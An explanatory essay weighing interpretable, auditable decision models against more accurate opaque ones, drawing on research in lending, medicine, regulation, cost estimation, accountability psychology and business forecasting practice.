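# Do decision makers choose auditable AI advisors over more accurate opaque ones?

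## The choice between a checkable advisor and a more accurate one

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies take advice from statistical models about matters such as whom to lend to and how much a new railway will cost. People can check some of these models line by line. Others, including most neural networks, use so many interacting calculations that nobody can follow how they reach an output. When the opaque model is more accurate, whoever selects the model has to decide how much accuracy they would give up for reasoning that can be checked. Evidence on this choice comes from psychology, management research, computer science and medicine, and the studies differ in the people and kinds of model they examine.

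Suppose a lender can choose between a points score and a neural network to judge applications for home-equity credit lines, which homeowners secure against their houses. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares both kinds of tool on about 10,000 anonymized applications from real homeowners. Each application came with 23 facts from credit bureaus, and the task was to predict whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

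The points score in that comparison divides the 23 facts into ten groups. One group, for example, contains three measures of how long an applicant has held credit. A small formula turns each group into its own probability of default, and another formula weights and combines the ten probabilities. The designers also constrained the score so that a longer credit history can never raise the estimated risk. For one sample applicant, late payments contributed 1.973 points of risk and the age of the accounts contributed 1.947. A loan officer who knows that the late payments were a bank's clerical error can see which line to correct and work out the remaining risk. An ordinary neural network mixes all 23 facts together from the first step, so its intermediate numbers don't correspond to anything a loan officer could name.

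On these data the lender would have faced no dilemma, because the points score predicted defaults at least as well as the networks did. The dilemma arises only if there is an accuracy gap, meaning a difference in error between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model on the same task. How often such a gap exists is disputed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must be traded for interpretability a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features, but many practitioners take the trade-off for granted.

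### Interpretable, opaque and auditable

An interpretable model, such as a short rule list, a points score or a small linear formula, is simple enough for a person to read directly. Rudin prints a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A 22-year-old and a 40-year-old who each have two prior offences can both see why the model predicts arrest only for the younger one.

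A model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output even with full access to it. Rudin uses "black box" more broadly, for proprietary models as well as complicated ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps the formula secret, but she judges from the documentation that COMPAS would count as interpretable if the formula were published. Publishing a large neural network would do very little to help people follow how it produces its output.

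An advisor is auditable if a third party can inspect and dispute how it gets from its inputs to its estimates or recommendations. The advisor may be software, a consultant or a method in a handbook. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, it is interpretable in form, but a defendant's lawyer cannot audit it.

A readable model does not guarantee that people will understand it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) gave people models that predicted students' performance and house prices. Some participants saw a decision tree, a branching chart of questions that most specialists consider interpretable. When asked which feature mattered most, they often picked the one at the top of the chart, whether or not it was correct. Overall, people understood the interpretable models no better than the black boxes. The researchers tested whether people could anticipate a model's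 output and name its most important feature, which requires knowing what the model does. An auditor also needs to know how the model works, so the result is stronger evidence against assuming that people understand readable models than against auditing.

### Estimates in parts and estimates of the whole

Being auditable is different from being broken into steps, though people sometimes treat the two as synonymous. Cost estimation illustrates the difference. A decomposable estimate combines separate estimates of the parts by a stated rule. A holistic estimate covers the whole in one step, by overall judgment or by comparison with similar cases.

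The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes both kinds in its guidance for estimators. GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* illustrates the decomposable kind, called engineering build-up, with the sheet metal around an aircraft's engine inlet. The estimator starts with 2,000 hours of labour for the similar part on an F/A-18 fighter and multiplies by 1.2, a factor based on past overruns on that aircraft, to get 2,400 hours. Multiplying by 1.48 to add support staff gives 3,552 hours. The estimator does the same for every part of the aircraft and adds up the results.

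Estimation by analogy, the holistic kind, can take a single line. If an existing engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust cost $5.2 million, a new one with 16,000 pounds should cost about $6.9 million. The guide lists build-up as "easily audited", but it also says analogy has a "good audit trail". A critic can see the comparison and the scaling rule, and can object that cost may not rise in proportion to thrust. GAO rules out adding 20 percent for complexity without being able to say why. That adjustment would be just as hard to check in a build-up with a thousand lines.

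Reference class forecasting takes the holistic approach further. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the procedure for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their actual outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecast uses almost none of the new project's details, but an outsider can still check the records and argue that the forecaster chose the wrong comparisons.

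Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team disregarded this and finished eight years later. This is only an anecdote, but the estimate based on comparable teams, which ignored the details of the project, was more accurate and no harder to check. Auditability and accuracy need not conflict, and a preference for visible reasoning is different from a preference for estimates that people can test.

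### Explanations after the fact

A buyer who wants an opaque model's accuracy but also some explanation of its outputs can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. People who check their credit scores regularly see such explanations. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes a consumer who is praised for low credit usage and told that lower is better, but also warned that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both messages may be true of the hidden formula, but without seeing it, the consumer can't tell whether opening another account would help.

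An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Rudin illustrates how far the two can diverge with a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but does not use race. Because these factors correlate with race in the available data, a second model that imitates the first could match its predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested for being black. That rule would misdescribe how the first model makes its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to be the model's actual reasoning.

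An experiment in which explanations improve decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its output is supposedly based on. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because they would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked.

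Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model requires a test that the explanation could fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. One such test replaces the model's internal settings with random ones. If the explanation method still returns the same picture, the picture carried no information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same kind of test to supposedly interpretable models. Researchers had treated "attention", a component of language models that weights some words above others, as an explanation until later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

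A buyer who sees only the finished explanation usually can't test whether it faithfully describes how the system reached its advice. Apparent auditability is the impression that people can check a system, and it may not match how faithful the system's explanations are.

### Who does the choosing

At least four parties have a stake in the lender's decision. The deployer, here the bank's management, chooses the system. Loan officers use its output every day, applicants live with the result, and a financial regulator may examine the decisions afterwards. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles, which also include the system's makers and the people whose records were used to train it. They point out that the parties' goals can clash. A loan applicant wants to know what would lower the risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants who know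 this will game the score.

Researchers often quote studies of one group as evidence about another. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations from 2012 to 2022. The intended users were only lay people in 69.1 percent of the studies and only specialists in the relevant field, such as clinicians or lawyers, in 6.4 percent. Yet 68.2 percent of the papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" at large, or about other contexts and times. Lay participants are a reasonable stand-in for loan applicants but a poor one for a bank's management, which chooses once for thousands of later decisions, may have test results to compare, and may have to defend the choice to a regulator.

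### Three claims

The claim that decision makers favour auditable advisors over more accurate opaque ones can mean three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A preference for auditable advisors can mean that people who are offered both advisors and told which is more accurate pick the auditable one often enough to matter. Surveys measure what people say they would choose (stated preference), which can differ from what they choose when the choice has consequences (revealed preference). The preference may also depend on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish them.

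Decision makers may sincerely prefer auditable advisors without affecting what their organizations deploy, because price, habit or a supplier's sales force may settle the purchase. Rudin reports that her short rule list and COMPAS, a proprietary tool that draws on more than 130 factors, had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. The rule list is free and anyone can read it, but as of 2018 it had not slowed the courts' move towards proprietary tools. Rudin notes that nobody has an obvious way to make money from so simple a model. This is only one case, and weak evidence of how organizations choose in general.

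Lastly, it can mean that the preference rewards systems for seeming auditable more than for explaining themselves truthfully. This would happen if buyers pay more for systems that give reasons but cannot or do not check whether those reasons are faithful. Suppliers would then gain more from making explanations persuasive than from making them correct. The claim fails if buyers test explanations before relying on them, or if they insist on models whose form leaves little room for a false explanation.

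### Fifty mistakes against 150

Whether people end up with more mistakes by choosing the auditable advisor depends on how they use the chance to check it. Over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a hypothetical opaque advisor with a 5 percent error rate would make 50 mistakes, while a hypothetical auditable advisor with a 15 percent error rate would make 150.

If nobody reviews the advice, the auditable advisor costs 100 extra mistakes. It draws level only if reviewers, helped by the visible reasoning, correct 100 of its 150 mistakes, net of any right answers they wrongly overturn. Call the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct the catch rate, *c*, and the share of right advice that they wrongly overturn *w*. The auditable advisor does at least as well when

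150*c* − 850*w* ≥ 100.

If reviewers never overturn a right answer, they have to catch two-thirds of the mistakes. If they overturn 2 percent of the right answers, they add 17 new mistakes and have to catch 78 percent of the original ones. Once they overturn about 6 percent, even catching every mistake is not enough. Because right answers far outnumber wrong ones, overturning even a small share of them can cancel much of the benefit of catching mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the standard terms for the two failures: over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

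This calculation leaves out several things that would change the threshold. Reviewers may also correct some of the opaque advisor's mistakes from their own knowledge. If they correct 10 of its 50, the auditable advisor needs a net 110 corrections to match it. If they instead distrust the opaque advisor, overturning 20 of its right answers and catching none of its mistakes, it ends with 70 mistakes and the auditable advisor needs only 80 net corrections. A loan that goes bad and a refusal to a sound borrower also harm different people by different amounts.

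Inspection can also remove many mistakes at once. If 60 of the 150 mistakes come from a single bad rule, an auditor who finds and repairs that rule removes all 60, and reviewers then need a net 40 corrections among the remaining 90. Rudin describes something similar from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

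Nobody can infer the catch rate from a model's design. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), participants saw identical price predictions for apartments, with the model's formula either visible or hidden. In some of the experiments, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the model's large mistakes. Those participants were lay people, as were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A lender will probably have to measure the catch rate of its own loan officers.

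## Why people who must answer for a decision may want reasons more than accuracy

The comparison of 50 mistakes with 150 included only the lender's losses. The manager who picks the model also has a reputation to protect, and may have to explain a bad loan to a director, a regulator or a court. A mistake may harm the manager less if the decision came with a reason, so the manager's best choice can differ from the lender's.

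### Answering for the method or for the result

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Much depends on what people have to answer for. Under process accountability, evaluators judge how somebody reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they judge how it turned out.

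Most organizations mix process and outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe a long debate over the right balance in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to punish employees for results they can't control, since this mostly rewards the lucky. Their opponents reply that employees judged on process can follow the approved steps, get poor results and say they did everything expected of them.

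An auditable advisor is useful to managers who are judged on how they make decisions, because it provides the reasoning their evaluators will want to see. If they are judged on results, they should care more about the advisor's error rate.

In most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues review, process accountability improved people's thinking. For example, it made their probability estimates more realistic and made them less likely to keep putting money into failing projects. But the participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to prepare for any question. Managers in real organizations often know which methods their superiors consider sensible. Patil and colleagues warn that people may then simply use the accepted method, even if it is a bad one.

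Professionals sometimes tailor their evidence to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. It reports that accountability did not always lead participants to emphasize the most accurate information, and could also lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to.

People judged on results may still not adopt the most accurate tool. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy became less likely to use a simple formula that the experimenters had given them, and instead looked for something better.

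The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky proposed a more general account, called reason-based choice, in which people often settle a difficult choice by looking for a reason that would justify one option over the others, even if nobody else will ask for it. An irrelevant option can therefore change what they choose. Suppose a bank is torn between a points score for $50,000 and a more accurate network for $80,000, and a supplier then offers a worse points score for $60,000. The bank shouldn't buy the third product, but it can now easily justify the first as cheaper and better than the third. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, and Patil and colleagues cite evidence that having to justify one's procedure can make people more prone to it.

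A low error rate is an easy reason to give for using a model in general, but complaints usually concern a single case. A director who asks why the bank lent to a builder who went bankrupt will not learn much from hearing that the model is right 95 percent of the time.

### Knowingly choosing second best

Managers sometimes choose an option they believe is worse for the organization because it protects them if something goes wrong. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call this a defensive decision in *C. Y. A*, and they tried to measure how common it is in a large German public administration. Managers at each of six levels passed the invitation down to subordinates who also managed staff, and 950 of the roughly 20,000 managers took part. The researchers asked them how many of their ten most important decisions in the past 12 months had a defensive component.

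The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions out of ten. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent reported five or more. Managers whose teams treated failures as something to learn from, instead of looking for a culprit, reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31. The survey can't establish which caused which.

The managers also gave 298 usable examples, of which about 35 percent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19 percent giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept an unsuitable senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not regard legal consequences as an important cause.

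These answers are good evidence that managers will admit to putting their own protection first. They are weaker evidence about how managers choose an AI model, because the managers all worked in one organization and were recalling decisions of every kind. Some of the examples hardly look self-protective, such as staying with a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another. The most common motive, avoiding a quarrel, would favour an auditable advisor only if using the opaque one were more likely to cause a quarrel.

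The option that best protects a decision maker from blame can be the riskier one for the organization. In *Defensive decision making*, Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) give the example of financial analysts who knew before the 2008 crisis that they were holding toxic assets. They kept them, as everyone else did, because they could have been blamed for selling if the bubble had not burst. If most banks bought the same neural network, a manager could have the same motive for buying it. Marx-Fleck and colleagues also argue that people are more likely to protect themselves when their jobs feel insecure, and less likely to in teams where it feels safe to make mistakes.

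### A manager's arithmetic

Blame can reverse a choice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the opaque advisor still makes mistakes in 5 percent of decisions, while loan officers' reviews have cut the auditable advisor's error rate from 15 percent to 10 percent. Each mistake costs the manager 1 unit as a share of the bank's loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The manager also takes 9 units of blame for a mistake nobody can explain, but only 1 for a mistake that comes with a reason.

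The manager's expected cost per decision is the error rate multiplied by the sum of the personal loss and the blame:

- opaque advisor: 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5
- auditable advisor: 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.2

The manager is better off with the auditable advisor, although the bank suffers twice as many mistakes. At these error rates, the manager will prefer the auditable advisor whenever an unexplained mistake brings more than 3 units of blame.

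A vendor can reverse the result by accepting responsibility for the opaque model's mistakes. If the vendor takes 8 of the 9 units of blame, the manager's expected loss from using the opaque advisor is only 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.1, and the manager and the bank both prefer it. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire consultants to back a decision they have already made, so that the consultants can take the blame if it fails. A well-known software company could serve the same purpose.

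The bank could also tie the manager's pay more closely to results. If the manager's share of the loss rose above 7 units per mistake, the manager would do better with the opaque advisor, even with all 9 units of blame.

### What the organization gains from reasons

Managers may also want reasons because reasons help the organization. Loan officers, for example, may use them to catch mistakes.

Visible reasoning can also warn people that conditions have changed. Suppose a points score counts an existing home-equity credit line in an applicant's favour, because people with such credit lines repaid reliably while house prices were rising. When prices start to fall, a loan officer who can see that rule can question it straight away. With an opaque model, the bank may not discover the problem until borrowers default. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman,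 2026) cites an experiment in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. People who saw only its answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

Reasons also let applicants contest the grounds of a decision. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still think it unfair that the bank weighs one of them so heavily. Buijsman points out that data and performance figures are not enough to make this objection, because the applicant first has to know what led to the decision. In some cases the law also requires lenders to give reasons.

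### Should accuracy come first?

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without being sure why it works. Patients accepted these drugs because they helped. A less accurate model will miss some diseases and send some healthy people for needless tests. London therefore called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain enough in return.

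*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) replies that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice. An opaque system's accuracy benefits patients only if doctors use the system, interpret its output well and act on it. The paper cites research suggesting that people reject an algorithm's advice more often when they find the algorithm opaque. It adds that choosing an interpretable model may not require giving up accuracy, since Rudin disputes that such models are less accurate.

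If doctors refuse to use opaque systems, designers have a practical reason to build interpretable ones, even if the doctors are wrong to refuse. The gap between accuracy and patients' health is a better argument for the doctors' preference. Hatherley and colleagues use it to show that a less accurate system could lead to better health in some cases, but they do not cite a trial in which one did. Under London's condition about concrete assurance, both sides could accept the result of such a trial. Until someone runs one, they disagree about which system to favor.

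Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, think people can sometimes settle the choice between accuracy and interpretability without weighing moral values. If people specify exactly what a model is for and where they will use it, they may find a model that offers both, or find that one candidate is clearly better for that purpose.

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, they still favour explanations for many current systems. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5 percent of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, they were right only 53.9 percent of the time, because they stuck to their first answer in 72 percent of their disagreements with it.

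This shows that people can fail to benefit from a system's accuracy, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He suspects they failed because they didn't give people a real understanding of the system, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce over-reliance. His case therefore depends partly on better explanations than most systems now provide.

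Buijsman brings together arguments from other philosophers who defend explanations on procedural grounds, which would hold even if explanations changed no outcomes. These philosophers argue that people subject to a decision need reasons to make their own case and to plan their lives around the rules that apply to them. Some add that an institution has legitimate authority over people only if it owes them an explanation.

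Buijsman recommends keeping opaque models away from decisions that people may need to contest, not giving them up altogether. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system pays any claim that scores high enough. Employees examine all the other claims without seeing the system's advice, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain the reasons for it. A lender could likewise let a neural network approve the easy applications and leave the rest to loan officers. The lender would keep some of the network's accuracy and could still explain every refusal, but the loan officers would have to judge the hardest cases without the network's help.

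### When a regulator should insist on simple models

A regulator has to decide whether lenders may use opaque models. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a game between a lender and a regulator with different goals. The lender can build a model of any complexity, but the regulator can take in only a simple summary of it, which is the linear formula in a few chosen variables that comes closest to the model's predictions.

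The regulator can respond by restricting lenders to simple formulas in a few variables. It then sees and controls the whole formula, but loses the predictive value of the other variables. Alternatively, it can allow any model and dictate what the summary must look like. The lender then complies on the few variables in the summary and uses the rest as it likes.

Write *L* for the predictions the lender would ideally make and *R* for the predictions the regulator would ideally want. For any set of predictions *g*, let *U*(*g*) be the average squared error that remains after the best simple formula has tried to match *g*. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

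*U*(*L* − *R*) < *U*(*R*).

The regulator should insist on simple models when the part of its disagreement with lenders that the summary fails to capture exceeds the accuracy a simple model would give up, measured against the regulator's own ideal. If the lost accuracy is 4, for example, the regulator should allow complex models when the hidden disagreement is 1 and insist on simple ones when it is 6. So a regulator has grounds to ban complex models when its disagreement with lenders is large and hard to summarize, or when simple models predict nearly as well.

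This condition applies when the two sides want different predictions for the same people. If they agree about everyone's risk and differ only in which people they care about most, a flexible model can serve both, and the regulator has no reason to restrict it.

The choice of summary also matters. In one of the paper's examples, having a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender cares about the average and counts it in the applicant's favour, but a regulator worried about downturns would count it against the applicant. A summary of how the model treats past defaults could describe the model well on average and completely miss this disagreement, which a summary of how it treats home-equity credit lines would reveal.

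Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for predicting default. An unconstrained lender would have been 4.5 percentage points less likely to approve applicants from ethnic and racial minorities than other applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple regression narrowed this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. When the regulator constrained a general summary of a complex model, the gap fell to 0.9 points. Constraining a summary aimed at group differences brought the gap close to zero, and the predictions remained good.

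The result is a strong argument against banning all complex models. It is a weaker argument against interpretable models, because the simple model was a regression on a few variables, much cruder than the points score that matched neural networks on the home-equity data. The theory also does not count the benefit of simple models helping reviewers catch mistakes. And it assumes that the summary correctly describes the model, so a lender that could submit a flattering but false summary would escape the constraint.

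### Inspection as ritual

Flattering summaries can succeed if nobody tests them, and sociologists have long suspected that much inspection works this way. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued similarly that auditors often check that an organization has a system of controls, which can reassure outsiders without showing much about the quality of the work. Patil and colleagues cite Meyer and Rowan for the worry that process accountability can decay into bureaucratic ritual.

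Explanations of a model could become part of such a ritual. A bank might attach an explanation to every decision, and its auditors might confirm that each file contains one without checking whether it accurately describes how the model reached its output.

This could be attractive to the manager. If the manager buys the opaque advisor with a post-hoc explanation that everyone accepts, mistakes stay at 5 percent and blame falls to 1 unit. The expected loss is then 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the auditable advisor. This works even if the explanation is false, as long as people believe it.

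The calculation would change if investigators actually tested the explanations. If they discovered that an explanation was false, the manager might take 20 units of blame instead of 1. With these invented figures, the manager would return to the auditable advisor if investigators exposed a false explanation after more than about one in ten mistakes. Meyer and Rowan were writing about organizations in general, decades before banks used neural networks. Their theory makes it plausible that buyers reward the appearance of auditability, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

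### Where the preference should be strong

If blame drives the preference for auditable advisors, the preference should be strongest where outcomes are slow, rare or disputed. The true cost of a railway emerges years after the forecast, and people can then argue over whether the forecasters or the builders were at fault. A manager can defend relying on such a forecast with little except the method behind it. A supermarket that forecasts its daily sales, by contrast, can score every forecast the next day. If an opaque model keeps doing well there, the manager can cite its record to defend using it, and would have to justify ignoring it.

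Blattner and colleagues similarly expect regulators to have less need to restrict complex models once they can observe the consequences. They also warn that consequences arrive late and that bad luck can be mistaken for a bad choice. Lenders see only some of the consequences. A bank learns within a couple of years whether its borrowers repaid, but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

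Slow outcomes could also give managers a more respectable reason than self-protection to prefer an auditable advisor. If nobody will know for ten years which advisor is more accurate, checking the reasoning may be the best test available. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to vary who takes the blame while keeping the speed of feedback the same. If managers are protecting themselves, they should lose interest in the auditable advisor when a vendor accepts liability or when nobody will ask them to justify the choice. If they want reasons to catch mistakes, they should still want them when nobody will ask, but only where somebody has the time and knowledge to check. If buyers pay extra for explanations that nobody will check, that would be evidence for the ritual theory.

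## How organizations pick methods for forecasts, project costs and hiring

Long before neural networks came on the market, companies, transport ministries and personnel departments were choosing between methods that outsiders can check and methods they can't. A company can forecast its sales with a statistical formula or a manager's hunch. An employer can score applicants by a fixed rule or discuss them until everyone agrees. Both main methods of estimating a railway's cost give outsiders something to check, though not the same thing. More than forty years of surveys and experiments cover these choices, and the hiring evidence goes against the idea that people generally prefer the option they can check.

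### What forecasters say they want

Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, asked people at a conference in Quebec City to write down, with no list to choose from, how they would judge methods that project past figures into the future. Of the 145 replies they kept, 75 from practitioners and 70 from academics, 126 mentioned accuracy. Ease of interpretation came second with 55, ahead of cost and ease of use, and practitioners and academics mentioned it about equally often.

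Yokum and Armstrong (1995), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead asked 322 forecasting experts to rate a printed list of 13 criteria from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (important). Accuracy again came first, with an average of 6.20. Ease of interpretation came fourth with 5.69, behind timeliness and the savings from better decisions. This narrow gap may understate how much more the experts valued accuracy, because they could rate one criterion highly without rating another lower, and all 13 averages were above the midpoint of the scale.

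The experts included 40 decision makers, who use forecasts, and 94 researchers. Their average ratings differed:

| Criterion | Decision makers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.20 | 6.39 |
| Ease of interpretation | 5.82 | 5.54 |
| Ease of use | 5.84 | 5.47 |
| Ease of implementation | 5.80 | 5.24 |
| Theoretical relevance | 3.72 | 4.81 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for ease of interpretation. Decision makers clearly cared more than researchers about methods that are easy to run, but it is less clear that they cared more about methods that are easy to check. "Ease of interpretation" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a method produces a tidy chart or that a reader can follow its steps.

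In a second study, Yokum and Armstrong asked 27 conference participants to rate seven criteria separately for eight situations. About 41 percent of the time, the participants rated some other criterion at least as high as accuracy. This happened more often when the task required many forecasts than when it required few. They also rated ease of interpretation as more important for econometric models, which relate sales to causes such as price and advertising, than for methods that simply extend a trend. Yokum and Armstrong suggest that users of an econometric model may care more about how strongly each cause affects sales than about the forecast. Those users would have a reason to value interpretation that is unrelated to auditing.

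Neither survey asked how much accuracy respondents would give up. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018) reports that simple statistical methods had proved at least as accurate as sophisticated ones in tests on new data, so the question may not have seemed pressing at the time of the surveys. Since then, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning has won a major forecasting competition, so forecasters today are more likely to face a trade-off. Carbone and Armstrong also wondered whether people acted on the preferences they expressed.

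### What companies use

*Forecasting Practices in US Corporations* (Sanders and Manrodt, 1994) surveyed 500 companies. Managers knew more about quantitative methods than in the past but used them no more often, and still relied largely on judgment. They blamed a lack of relevant data and weak support from their organizations. When they used a formula, they often adjusted its output. Most managers also preferred forecasts that erred high or low, depending on what their organization rewarded.

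This reliance on judgment probably made their forecasts less accurate. *The efficacy of using judgmental versus quantitative forecasting methods in practice* (Sanders and Manrodt, 2003) used a survey of 240 firms to compare those that relied mainly on judgment with those that relied mainly on quantitative methods. The firms using quantitative methods had much lower forecast errors, and were about equally common across industries and firm sizes. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the method, because the firms relying on judgment also had less usable data and might have forecast badly with any method.

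Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers about "systematic" forecasting, meaning statistical or machine-learning methods with some room for human adjustment. Of these managers, 28 percent said their firms always used such methods, and 44 percent said their firms rarely or never did. Half of the managers in larger firms said "always", compared with 16 percent in small ones. The researchers sent more than 10,000 invitations, so the few who answered may have been unusually interested in forecasting.

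Ninety-two of the firms that rarely or never used these methods gave reasons. Fifty-two said they were too small to hire a specialist, 40 didn't know the methods, and 28 were satisfied with what they already did. Only 11 distrusted the results of commercial forecasting software, and 5 expected the forecasts to be too inaccurate. The recorded reasons did not include difficulty explaining a forecast.

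Difficulty understanding the method did come up in 20 longer interviews with forecasters and consultants. Most people who use forecasts have no technical training, and Goodwin and colleagues think these users can lose trust in machine-learning forecasts they can't follow. But the interviewees also described motives that have little to do with understanding. Managers wanted to feel that a forecast was theirs and to show how well they knew the market. Some sales departments kept their forecasts low so that they could beat them, and other staff raised forecasts to please their superiors, both of which are harder to do when an independent formula produces the forecast.

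Nobody else can retrace a manager's hunch, so a firm that relies on hunches is using a method that is harder to audit and probably less accurate than the alternative. Most of these firms don't seem to have weighed the two methods against each other. They lacked the staff, data or knowledge to use the alternative.

Owning forecasting software doesn't guarantee that people can check the forecast. Interviewees told Goodwin and colleagues that some forecasters secretly changed a formula's settings, or how much past data it used, until it produced the number they wanted. A director would then see a statistical forecast and no sign that somebody had picked the answer first. Goodwin and colleagues add that suppliers are happy to make forecasts easy to override, while using the software still makes the process look scientific. These reports come from a handful of interviews, but they describe forecasts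 that only appeared auditable, even though the formula may have been simple.

Firms could find out whether such adjustments help by comparing forecast errors before and after, but barely half of those surveyed did so. A forecaster at an American medical equipment company who made the comparison found that two-thirds of the adjustments were upward. These generally made the forecasts worse, while the downward adjustments reduced errors significantly.

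### Costing a railway from its parts and from past projects

Public works differ because the people who estimate the cost usually need somebody else's money. Suppose a local authority wants the government to pay for a short railway line. In a bottom-up estimate, its engineers divide the job into parts and price each one: £40 million for track, £25 million for stations, £20 million for signalling and £15 million for land, for a total of £100 million. Traditionally they would then add a fixed allowance for surprises, often 10 percent, and ask for £110 million.

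Reference class forecasting replaces that fixed allowance with one drawn from the record of similar projects. The forecaster first collects completed railways and works out how far each one exceeded its estimate:

overrun = actual cost ÷ estimated cost − 1.

A line estimated at £200 million that cost £250 million has an overrun of 25 percent. The forecaster ranks all the overruns from smallest to largest. The funder then decides how much risk to accept and reads the matching overrun off the list.

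The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) has such a list, of 355 rail projects from around the world. Half of them overran by 19 percent or less, and 80 percent overran by 60 percent or less. If the new line resembles them, a budget of £119 million has an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £160 million has a four-in-five chance. The £110 million from the traditional method would probably not be enough.

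In this form, the method corrects a bottom-up estimate rather than replacing it, so an auditor can still object that the stations look too cheap. The choice of past projects can also change the budget substantially. Only 18 of the 355 projects were British. Their median overrun was 12 percent and the 80th percentile was 68 percent, which would change the two budgets to £112 million and £168 million. British projects are a closer comparison, but 18 is a small sample for estimating a one-in-five risk.

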